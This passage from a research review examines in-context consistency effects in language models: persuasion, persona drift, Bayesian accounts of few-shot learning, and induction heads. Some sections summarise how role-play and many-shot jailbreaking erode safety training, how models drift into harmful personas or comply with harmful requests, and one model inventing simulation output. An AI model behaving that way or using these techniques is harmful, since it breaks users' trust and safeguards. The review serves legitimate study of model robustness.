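| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
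| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Deliberate persuasion moved GPT-5 even further than debate did, changing 72.7% of its stated views when the other model argued from facts and data. Online research had less effect than reading, with changes of 1.7% to 10.8%, perhaps because research agents collect short excerpts rather than whole books.

Changes in the models' actions only loosely matched changes in their stated views. After reading, Gemini's actions changed about twice as often as its stated views. GPT-5's actions changed less often than its stated views in every test except online research. Over ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated views early, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. A developer who only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss a change in its actions.

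These percentages may overstate the text's effect, because they count every answer that changed, including any that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. After reading, the models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text. Shifts towards conservative positions were larger, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and had more room to move that way.

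It is less clear that these are in-context consistency effects. A model that changes its answers when given a good argument may be responding sensibly to it, and the arguments came from someone else. The reading test is closer to a consistency effect, because the model had to write a summary that captured the spirit of the text. Its own earlier turn therefore contained a sympathetic account of one side when it answered the policy questions. Specific facts don't seem to have been essential. On a smaller set of topics, Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each policy question, and Grok 4 changed its answers after conservative texts as often as before.

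### Persona drift in long conversations

Developers train chatbots to present a particular character, or *persona*, usually that of a helpful and rather impersonal assistant. *Persona drift* is a gradual move away from that character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews an early experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B showed persona drift within eight rounds of talking to itself.

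Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for this effect in 57 long sessions that volunteers had donated from their work with the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex. They copied each session up to a certain point, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and had a model answer. In a fresh chat, a model would typically reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant style. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

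In a test of 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. The largest drop in a fully tested model was 0.83, for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1's score hardly changed. In a later round of tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6's barely dropped, so newer models are not always more stable.

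Across the 57 sessions, this drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly, rather than building up turn by turn. Unrelated sessions produced a similar change, as did the same session in shuffled order. The cause therefore seems to be real working dialogue in general, not an accumulation of one particular behaviour. The change was also fairly superficial, since the models expressed preferences more freely but mostly still described themselves as AI systems.

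The size of the drop is also uncertain. For the main model tested, it averaged only 0.165 points across all sessions, and the five models that Ding and colleagues used as judges disagreed about whether the score had gone down or up. Most of the 23 models were reading a transcript written by a Claude model, so their results show how they respond to another model's history, not their own.

The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift in three open models using the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded each model's average activations while it played characters such as a ghost, a bard or a lawyer, and again while it behaved normally. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, the "Assistant Axis", which they used to track how close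 a model was to its usual persona.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding or writing kept all three models near their usual persona, while conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature moved them well away from it. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position relative to that persona, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. This counts against a simple consistency effect, in which each step away from the persona would make the next one more likely. Earlier turns may still have contributed indirectly by shaping what the simulated user said next.

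Lu and colleagues also asked a model to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The model complied more when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant persona. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis cut harmful answers to a set of role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

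### Inferring a character or copying a pattern

These effects have two common explanations. The model may treat the earlier turns as evidence about what kind of character is speaking and answer as that character would, or it may simply continue surface features of the text, such as a repeated word or format. Copying should produce effects that stay close to the examples, while inferring a character should affect any answer that character would give, even one that shares no words with the examples.

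The clearest evidence for inference comes from an experiment with harmless examples. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B short biographical questions and answers that were all true of Adolf Hitler, on details such as birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. None of the answers included his name or anything political. After about six examples, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. It was also asked five unrelated questions, on subjects such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. The score for how well its answers fitted a safe assistant fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100.

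Those examples contained nothing harmful to copy, so the model must have combined the details, recognised the person they describe, and drawn on what it had learned about him in training. The effect was weaker on a broader set of 38 questions, where the score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily but kept more of its usual values. Berczi and colleagues also tried examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, which had caused broad changes in earlier fine-tuning experiments. Putting as many as 90 of these in the context produced essentially no change of persona. This fits the inference account, because such facts do not point to any well-known character.

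Surface features still had a strong influence. In another test, Berczi and colleagues put special tags around the Hitler answers and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time and untagged ones mostly as the assistant. When they moved the tags to the assistant's answers, the result reversed. The model seems to have used the format to select which examples applied to the question, so inference and copying can work together.

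Camassa and Shiller's one-word answers are the strongest evidence of copying. In one trial, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that every answer from then on should be "USA", but answered "EU", which is hard to see as a considered judgement about its role. In another trial, however, the same model noticed that the earlier translations were in French, inferred that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and answered in French. That inference was about the user's wishes rather than the assistant's character.

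If models treat earlier turns as evidence of how the assistant behaves, telling them that someone else wrote those turns should weaken the effect. Camassa and Shiller tried this with six models, and five followed the original instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 points, but results varied too much between models for it to be statistically reliable. The warning also repeated the original instruction, and that repetition alone could have helped.

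The main challenge to the idea of an inferred character comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice or insecure code, then used the original model's activations to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the same training material in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. When prompts told a model to act as an evil character, harm did not decline with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on bad examples does not give a model a new persona, because a persona would affect all its answers, not mainly those close to the training data. But they changed the models'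 weights, so their result does not settle what happens when the bad examples are only in the context. A more direct test would use the same kind of distance to measure how far the effects of in-context examples spread.

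## Examples as evidence: the Bayesian account

When a model infers a character from earlier turns or recognises a familiar task from a few examples, it behaves as if it had worked out what kind of text it is in. The Bayesian account formalises this idea by assuming that the model acts as though it held several hypotheses about its context, such as "these labels follow the usual rule" or "this assistant gives reckless advice". Each hypothesis has a probability before the examples, called the *prior*, and a revised probability after them, called the *posterior*. The model's prediction for the next word is an average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

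The way models are trained gives some reason to expect this. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that a document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its latent concept. A model can predict the document's next word better if it infers this concept from the words so far. In their example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most probable continuation. On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well lead to "a physicist", but the two examples make it more likely that the text gives a nationality after each name.

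### From prior odds to posterior odds

Let c be the hypothesis that the text is of a kind that shows some behaviour, c′ the hypothesis that it is not, and x the examples. Bayes' rule gives P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x), and likewise for c′. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)].

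The posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better c predicts the examples than c′ does. If the examples are independent under each hypothesis, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per example. An example 1.65 times as likely under c as under c′ adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and one equally likely under both adds nothing.

This arithmetic helps explain several results from few-shot learning and injected histories. Random labels add terms that roughly cancel, while flipped labels add terms that all have the same sign. A document is about equally likely to contain bad advice whether the assistant is careful or reckless, so that advice should hardly change how the assistant behaves. The same advice in the assistant's own turns, however, is strong evidence of recklessness.

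Xie and colleagues proved that the inference works for one artificial kind of text, in which an unseen state determines each word and the concept determines how the states follow one another. If the examples are informative enough, the probability of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Few documents jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a few-shot prompt does, and each jump is misleading evidence about the concept. The information inside each example has to outweigh that evidence, so longer examples help.

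Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of this text, generated from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the training text had only one concept or when its words followed each other at random. They also failed on prompts from concepts that were not in the training text. This last failure poses a problem for the account, because Pan and colleagues found that large models can learn arbitrary new symbols as labels. Large models may have hypotheses general enough to cover new labels, such as "each class has its own symbol", but the toy experiment does not show that they do.

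The inference does not seem to need a particular attention circuit. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention heads, reached 95.8% accuracy on one version of the artificial text. The best Transformer, the design most current language models use, reached 84.7%.

### Why behaviour can switch suddenly

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule to predict how the probability of a behaviour grows with the number of examples, n. In their law, the posterior log-odds are

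log (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K n log (P⁺/P⁻),

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors of the two hypotheses, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that they give to each example. K is an efficiency coefficient, which allows one example to count as more or less than one unit of evidence.

Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had lower priors for unsafe behaviours, but its posteriors still rose to their ceiling with enough examples. Training that only lowers a prior increases the number of examples needed to produce a behaviour but doesn't remove it. This helps explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which very long prompts full of bad examples can undo safety training.

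In that law every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. Studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns instead, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence from N examples by a discount, N^−α, where α is between 0 and 1. The log-odds become

b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior log-odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. Converting log-odds L back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−L), produces an S-curve.

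The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are based on log-odds of b + 0.5N^0.7, where b is −4.6 for a behaviour with a prior probability of 1% and −6.9 for one with a prior probability of 0.1%. The last column uses b + 0.5N, without the discount.

| Examples | Prior 1% | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1%, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% | 60% |
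| 20 | 37% | 6% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 88% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The behaviour with a 1% prior reaches even odds after about 24 examples, and the one with a 0.1% prior after about 43, so making a behaviour ten times rarer less than doubles the number of examples needed. Without the discount, the 1% case takes only about 9. The log-odds rise smoothly, with each example adding slightly less than the one before. The probability still jumps because it responds most strongly to new evidence when it is near 50%.

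### Testing the S-curve

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on five personalities that chatbots normally avoid: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each personality, they used 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model could not score well by always agreeing. They placed 0 to 128 answered questions in the context and read the probability of the in-character answer to a new question directly from the model.

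They also used *activation steering*, which changed the models' activations as the models processed the context. They subtracted the average activations for out-of-character answers from the average for in-character ones, and added a multiple of the difference to one layer. Within a limited range, steering with strength m added a fixed amount, a·m, to the log-odds, however many examples the context held. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change to the prior. In the illustration above, steering that added 2.3 to the log-odds would move the 0.1% behaviour onto the 1% curve and cut the examples needed from 43 to 24. With stronger steering, the pattern no longer held, and the models' answers approached chance.

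The complete formula, a·m + b + γN^(1−α), has four parameters to fit for each behaviour. On held-out data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 with that of Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 with that of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personalities after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 for flipped labels and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

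These are close fits, but the test was fairly easy. The omitted data came from new steering strengths but covered the same behaviours and numbers of examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random prompts and chose behaviours they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The discount also comes from earlier measurements rather than from Bayes' rule, which would give a straight line if the examples were independent. Without its Bayesian interpretation, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and a power of N. More usefully, it predicted where the switch to a personality would occur, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models.

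### When the evidence is a copy

Adding up evidence is valid only if each item adds new information. If a report is right 65% of the time, one report moves someone from 50% to 65% confidence, and three independent reports that agree justify 86.5%. If the second and third are copies of the first, the justified confidence is still 65%, because the copies would exist whether the first was true or false.

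Models seem to make some allowance for repeated evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a single message changes a model's answer and used that to predict the effect of several. Most models discounted exact repetitions much more than predicted. Copies are harder to detect when the wording differs, as when several AI agents draw on the same document. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models reports that were 65% reliable and whose sources overlapped to varying degrees, then compared the answers with the exact posteriors. A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once, but following that rule did not always coincide with getting closer to the correct posterior. The benefit depended on how the model had treated the reports without the instruction.

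In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, then repeated the same assertion of a different answer up to 1,000 times and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never changed.

Their explanation is that attention computes a weighted average of the information at earlier positions. Suppose, as a simplification, that the question has a weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1. Together, the copies have half the total weight after 10 repetitions, 91% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Their share can't exceed 100%, and every copy contributes the same content, so further repetition eventually makes almost no difference.

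Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this for Transformers that use a common method of encoding word positions, assuming an unlimited context window and bounded activations. As the number of copies grows, the gap between the scores of the asserted answer and the original one approaches a fixed limit, which depends on the question and the model. If that limit favours the original answer, repetition cannot permanently switch the model to the asserted one.

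In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, most layers had settled by 1,000 repetitions, although under the strictest criterion only about a third of one model's layers had. An estimate of the limit correctly predicted whether the answer would change in 80% to 86% of cases on average. The estimate is calculated from the model's activations as it processes hundreds of copies, so these predictions are mainly a test of the theory's approximations, and the method cannot be used to predict the result from the question alone.

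Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. This does not refute the Bayesian account, since an ideal Bayesian would also give little weight to the thousandth copy of a statement. But the effect of repetition is limited because attention averages its inputs, and the same limit would apply if the thousand identical statements came from independent witnesses, whose agreement an ideal Bayesian would count as further evidence.

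The proof covers only exact copies, so it does not contradict the S-curve, where every example is different. It does show that belief need not approach certainty as the context grows. The formula used by Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, eventually takes any behaviour to 100%. Some models resist for a long time even when the examples vary, as Llama 3.3 70B did when contrary turns conflicted with its instruction.

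### The model's own output as evidence

A model's own output gives it no new evidence about its situation, because the model produced that output from information it already had. A system that chooses actions by predicting them treats its own actions as evidence anyway, and *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the resulting mistakes delusions. Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who examined their patients but did not write down what they saw. In those notes, a prescription for antibiotics is good evidence of a bacterial infection. If the model writes the prescription itself, it may go on to describe the infection even though it has not examined the patient.

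*Shaking the foundations* proposes, as a remedy, treating the system's actions as interventions. The system should learn from what happens after an action, but it should not infer anything from the fact that it took the action. No delusion arises when the text has no hidden causes of this kind.

The same reasoning shows how one error could lead to another. The earlier example had two sets of transcripts with independent errors, one from a model that is wrong 5% of the time and the other from a model that is wrong 40% of the time. If a single new model is trained to imitate both sets equally, its first answer is wrong 22.5% of the time. After an error, the probability that the text comes from the weaker source rises from 50% to 89% by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a second error rises to 36%. After a right answer, the chance of an error falls to 19%. These percentages are the same as before,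 but here the first error causes the increase, because the new model treats it as evidence about which source produced the text.

Across all runs, however, the second answer is still wrong 22.5% of the time, because right first answers are more common than wrong ones. A perfect Bayesian imitator would show an in-context consistency effect, with some runs going well and others badly, but its overall error rate would not rise.

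Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a test on this property. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction should stay the same on average after it generates more data for itself:

average of P(y | x, the model's own samples) = P(y | x).

They call a failure of this rule an introspective hallucination, because the model changes its prediction without any new information. Models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 were given 50 results from a biased coin and then generated more. Over 25 further results, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, the models drifted outside it more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

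Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but a narrower conclusion is safer because their test assumes that the model treats the data as draws whose order does not matter. Most of the text a model learns from is not like that. A list of coin flips on a web page may contain a pattern, or someone may have invented it to look random. A model that allowed for these possibilities could fail the test and still be Bayesian about a wider range of texts.

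### Behaving like a Bayesian and calculating like one

That defence makes the account harder to test, because defenders who may choose any hypotheses and priors can describe almost any behaviour as Bayesian after the fact. The account therefore has to predict something that rival accounts do not, and so far there is little evidence that it can. Arora and colleagues compared their law with three curves that have no Bayesian basis. In toy models, the Bayesian law best predicted later results from the first 5% of the examples. In seven real models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, all four curves fitted about equally well, with average errors between 16% and 17% of the typical probability. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

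GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the order of its examples, and Xie and colleagues saw differences of 10 to 40 points in their toy networks too. The Bayesian account also has difficulty explaining this, because reordering independent examples doesn't change their total evidence. However, Xie and colleagues' theory describes a model that has learned its training text perfectly, and real networks only approximate this.

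Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that a network applies Bayes' rule internally. A model may also be able to apply the rule on request even if its ordinary predictions violate it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this ability with an invented world of eight protein types. It gave models all the relevant probabilities and a series of experimental results, then asked for the posterior. Without reasoning, all five open models tested gave inaccurate answers. The newer ones often named the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than guessing.

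Newer models with reasoning switched on wrote out Bayes' rule and got almost exact answers. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one but made up its output. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the exact method. These successes involve explicit calculation, so they give little evidence about whether a model's word-by-word predictions follow Bayes' rule when it isn't asked for a posterior.

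Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. When the questions came in separate chats, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half the cases. When they all came in one chat, where each model could read its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

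## The copying mechanism inside the network

Bayes' rule may describe how a model's predictions change with its context, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network change them. Researchers have traced much of the simplest in-context consistency effect, repeating a word or phrase, to a small share of the network's attention heads.

An attention head uses *vectors*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, to determine how much information to take from each earlier token. It turns the current token's vector into a *query*, and the vector at each position so far into a *key* and a *value*. It scores how well each key matches the query, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's vector. If one position scores 6 and four others score 1, the first gets 97% of the weight, so the head in effect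 copies from that position alone.

### The induction circuit

Suppose the context is "A B C A B", where each letter is a token. The obvious next token is C, because C followed B the first time. Finding it takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now records that B came before it.
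2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the final B into a query that matches any position with B before it. C has such a record, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of C into the final position, which raises the logit of C.

If C has a probability of 1% and the head adds 3 to its logit, the probability rises to about 17%. Once the program appends C, the same steps favour A, then B, then C again, so the text can cycle indefinitely.

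The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training, so researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens repeated several times. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average share of attention it gives, at each repeated token, to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

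### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 Transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in *loss* (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same short period.

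The change improved some predictions and worsened others. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers in general. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the network's design. Models with one layer cannot normally form induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improves. One-layer models did improve when each key could also include information about the preceding token. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this removal experiment on their large models.

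Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Deleting these samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating them sped it up. In-context learning changed in the same direction, while deleting or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX code and strings of nonsense. But the heads eventually formed even without the influential samples, so copying seems to come from repetition throughout the training text.

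### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they alternated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. The model labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top 1% of induction heads with average values, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered accuracy only to 85.9%.

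Leaving the induction heads in place but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones reduced accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage from removing the heads came from losing this attention pattern. The match doesn't have to be exact. In another task, the label "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal, and the examples never reused the words of the test pair. Removing 3% of all heads, chosen from the induction heads, cut accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing the same share at random left it at 98.3%.

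*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights also did much worse without them but still beat chance.

An induction head can be necessary for copying but not sufficient. Each layer also has a *feed-forward block*, which processes every position separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing this block from the layer with the strongest induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. A network can also copy by other means. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion weights with a purpose-built copying component. These models reproduced random sequences better than ordinary models did, with only 4 induction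 heads compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

### Heads that carry a task

Copying can't explain every few-shot answer. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right answer is "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the context. Some attention heads carry information about the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. Their combined output is a *function vector*. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

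Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the labels in those prompts, which made the examples useless, and replaced the head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

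Yin and Steinhardt next removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but some heads perform both functions. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were kept, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

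Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Induction heads mattered more for the gain in prediction between tokens 50 and 500, at least in models with more than 345 million weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three models of different designs. Crosbie and Shutova did measure few-shot accuracy, but they didn't exclude heads that also carry a task, so their figures probably overstate the role of copying. The letter patterns and invented labels they used may also depend on copying more than ordinary language tasks do.

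Induction heads might develop into function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether this step is necessary. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its predictions wherever it could have found the next token by copying, which was 31.7% of the training text. The trained model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. But on 34 tasks that call for new answers, like the one about capitals, it scored 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When no example in the prompt shared the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the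 ordinary model scored 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's 20.6% came from copying.

Models don't seem to need strong copying to learn tasks from examples, although Şahin and colleagues' model still had some weak induction heads, and their main results come from one training run of each kind. Chen and colleagues' evidence that the two develop together comes from very small models, where the distinction may matter less. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

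### Copying a meaning

A model can also copy the meaning of a word, which is more abstract than copying a token but less abstract than carrying over a task. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads, which they call *concept induction heads*, that attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry the whole word forward. To find out what different heads carry, they moved the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another in Llama-2-7B.

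| Heads | What they carry | Effect of moving their output to another translation prompt | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | The next token of an earlier match | Not tested | The model can't copy nonsense, and it paraphrases sentences that it should repeat exactly |
| Concept induction | The meaning of a word | "Child", taken from a Spanish–Italian prompt, comes out in Chinese in a Japanese–Chinese prompt | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer |
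| Function-vector | The task | The answer to a German–Russian prompt comes out in English, with the same meaning | Tasks other than exact copying suffer |

A model can still copy the meaning of a text without its exact wording. When asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8B with 32 token induction heads removed rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression. Concept induction heads and function-vector heads overlap somewhat, since the top concept induction head in each of the two Llama models was also that model's top function-vector head.

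### Repetition neurons and features

Attention heads find the earlier text, but some *neurons*, the individual units in feed-forward blocks, also respond to the repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with at most about 3 billion weights. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before a phrase began to repeat with its average over the next 30. A few neurons became much more active, and in Gemma-2B the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued.

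Setting these neurons to zero where a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui therefore attribute roughly 30% of the problem to them and leave the other 70% unexplained. Adding 1 to the neurons' activations caused loops in ordinary text. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about kitchen sinks, then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying of earlier text rather than just favouring words that are easy to repeat. But boosting random neurons also caused many loops, so a general disturbance can have a similar effect.

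How much disabling repetition neurons harms few-shot pattern recognition depends on which layers they are in. Doan and colleagues found that disabling 250 in the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B cut repetitive output by up to 40%, but lowered the model's recognition of patterns in few-shot examples by about 40 to 68 percentage points. Disabling 250 in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but lowered recognition by no more than 7 points. When they disabled the late neurons together with the top 3% of induction heads, recognition fell by over 90 points in three of five tasks. They infer that the heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons that continue it.

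A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that splits a model's activations into *features*, each meant to stand for one thing. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found features in the middle and last layers that increased repetition when strengthened and reduced it when turned off. The increase is weak evidence, because they chose the features by strengthening each one and looking for repetitive output. The reduction is more informative, and they report that turning the features off did not harm the models' performance.

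### Two routes into the same loop

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether one mechanism produces all repetition, mainly using Pythia-1.4B. If so, the same loop should look the same inside the network however it began. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to 50 characters and had the model continue each one with greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82% of the time. For these cases, they compared two prompts. The *natural* prompt was the opening plus whatever the model wrote before the loop began, and the second was only the looping phrase, written twice. Both prompts led the model to write the same loop, so any difference inside the network had to come from the text before the loop.

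In natural loops, the model assigned high probabilities to the repeated tokens from the first cycle onward. In loops prompted by repetition, the probabilities started much lower and rose sharply at around the second cycle. This contrast is partly due to the design, because greedy decoding selects text that the model already finds likely, while the phrase in a repetition prompt first appears with nothing to introduce it.

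Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continued the loop over the most likely token that would break it. In natural loops, many heads modestly favoured continuing, with no significant opposition from others. Prompted loops depended on a few heads, while others increasingly favoured breaking the loop. Two heads contributed to both kinds, but in natural loops their contribution peaked abruptly at the second cycle, by which point the text contained enough repetition to copy.

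For a third comparison, they used *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. After several cycles, prompted loops usually kept the same phrase. Natural loops also continued, but often with a different phrase. (In their discussion, Mahaut and Franzon say that the wording of prompted loops changes, which conflicts with these measurements.)

Copying can therefore sustain a natural loop that began for another reason. The first cycle is hard to explain as an in-context consistency effect, because there is nothing to repeat yet. The evidence for separate mechanisms is only suggestive, because Mahaut and Franzon did not remove the heads to see which loops would stop, and the smallest Pythia model relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

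### From words to behaviour

Token copying explains verbatim repetition well, such as a looping sentence, a repeated tool call or a run of "EU" answers. It explains less well why a model makes a new mistake after several different ones, or agrees with a new claim after agreeing with others, because the new answer may share few words with the earlier ones.

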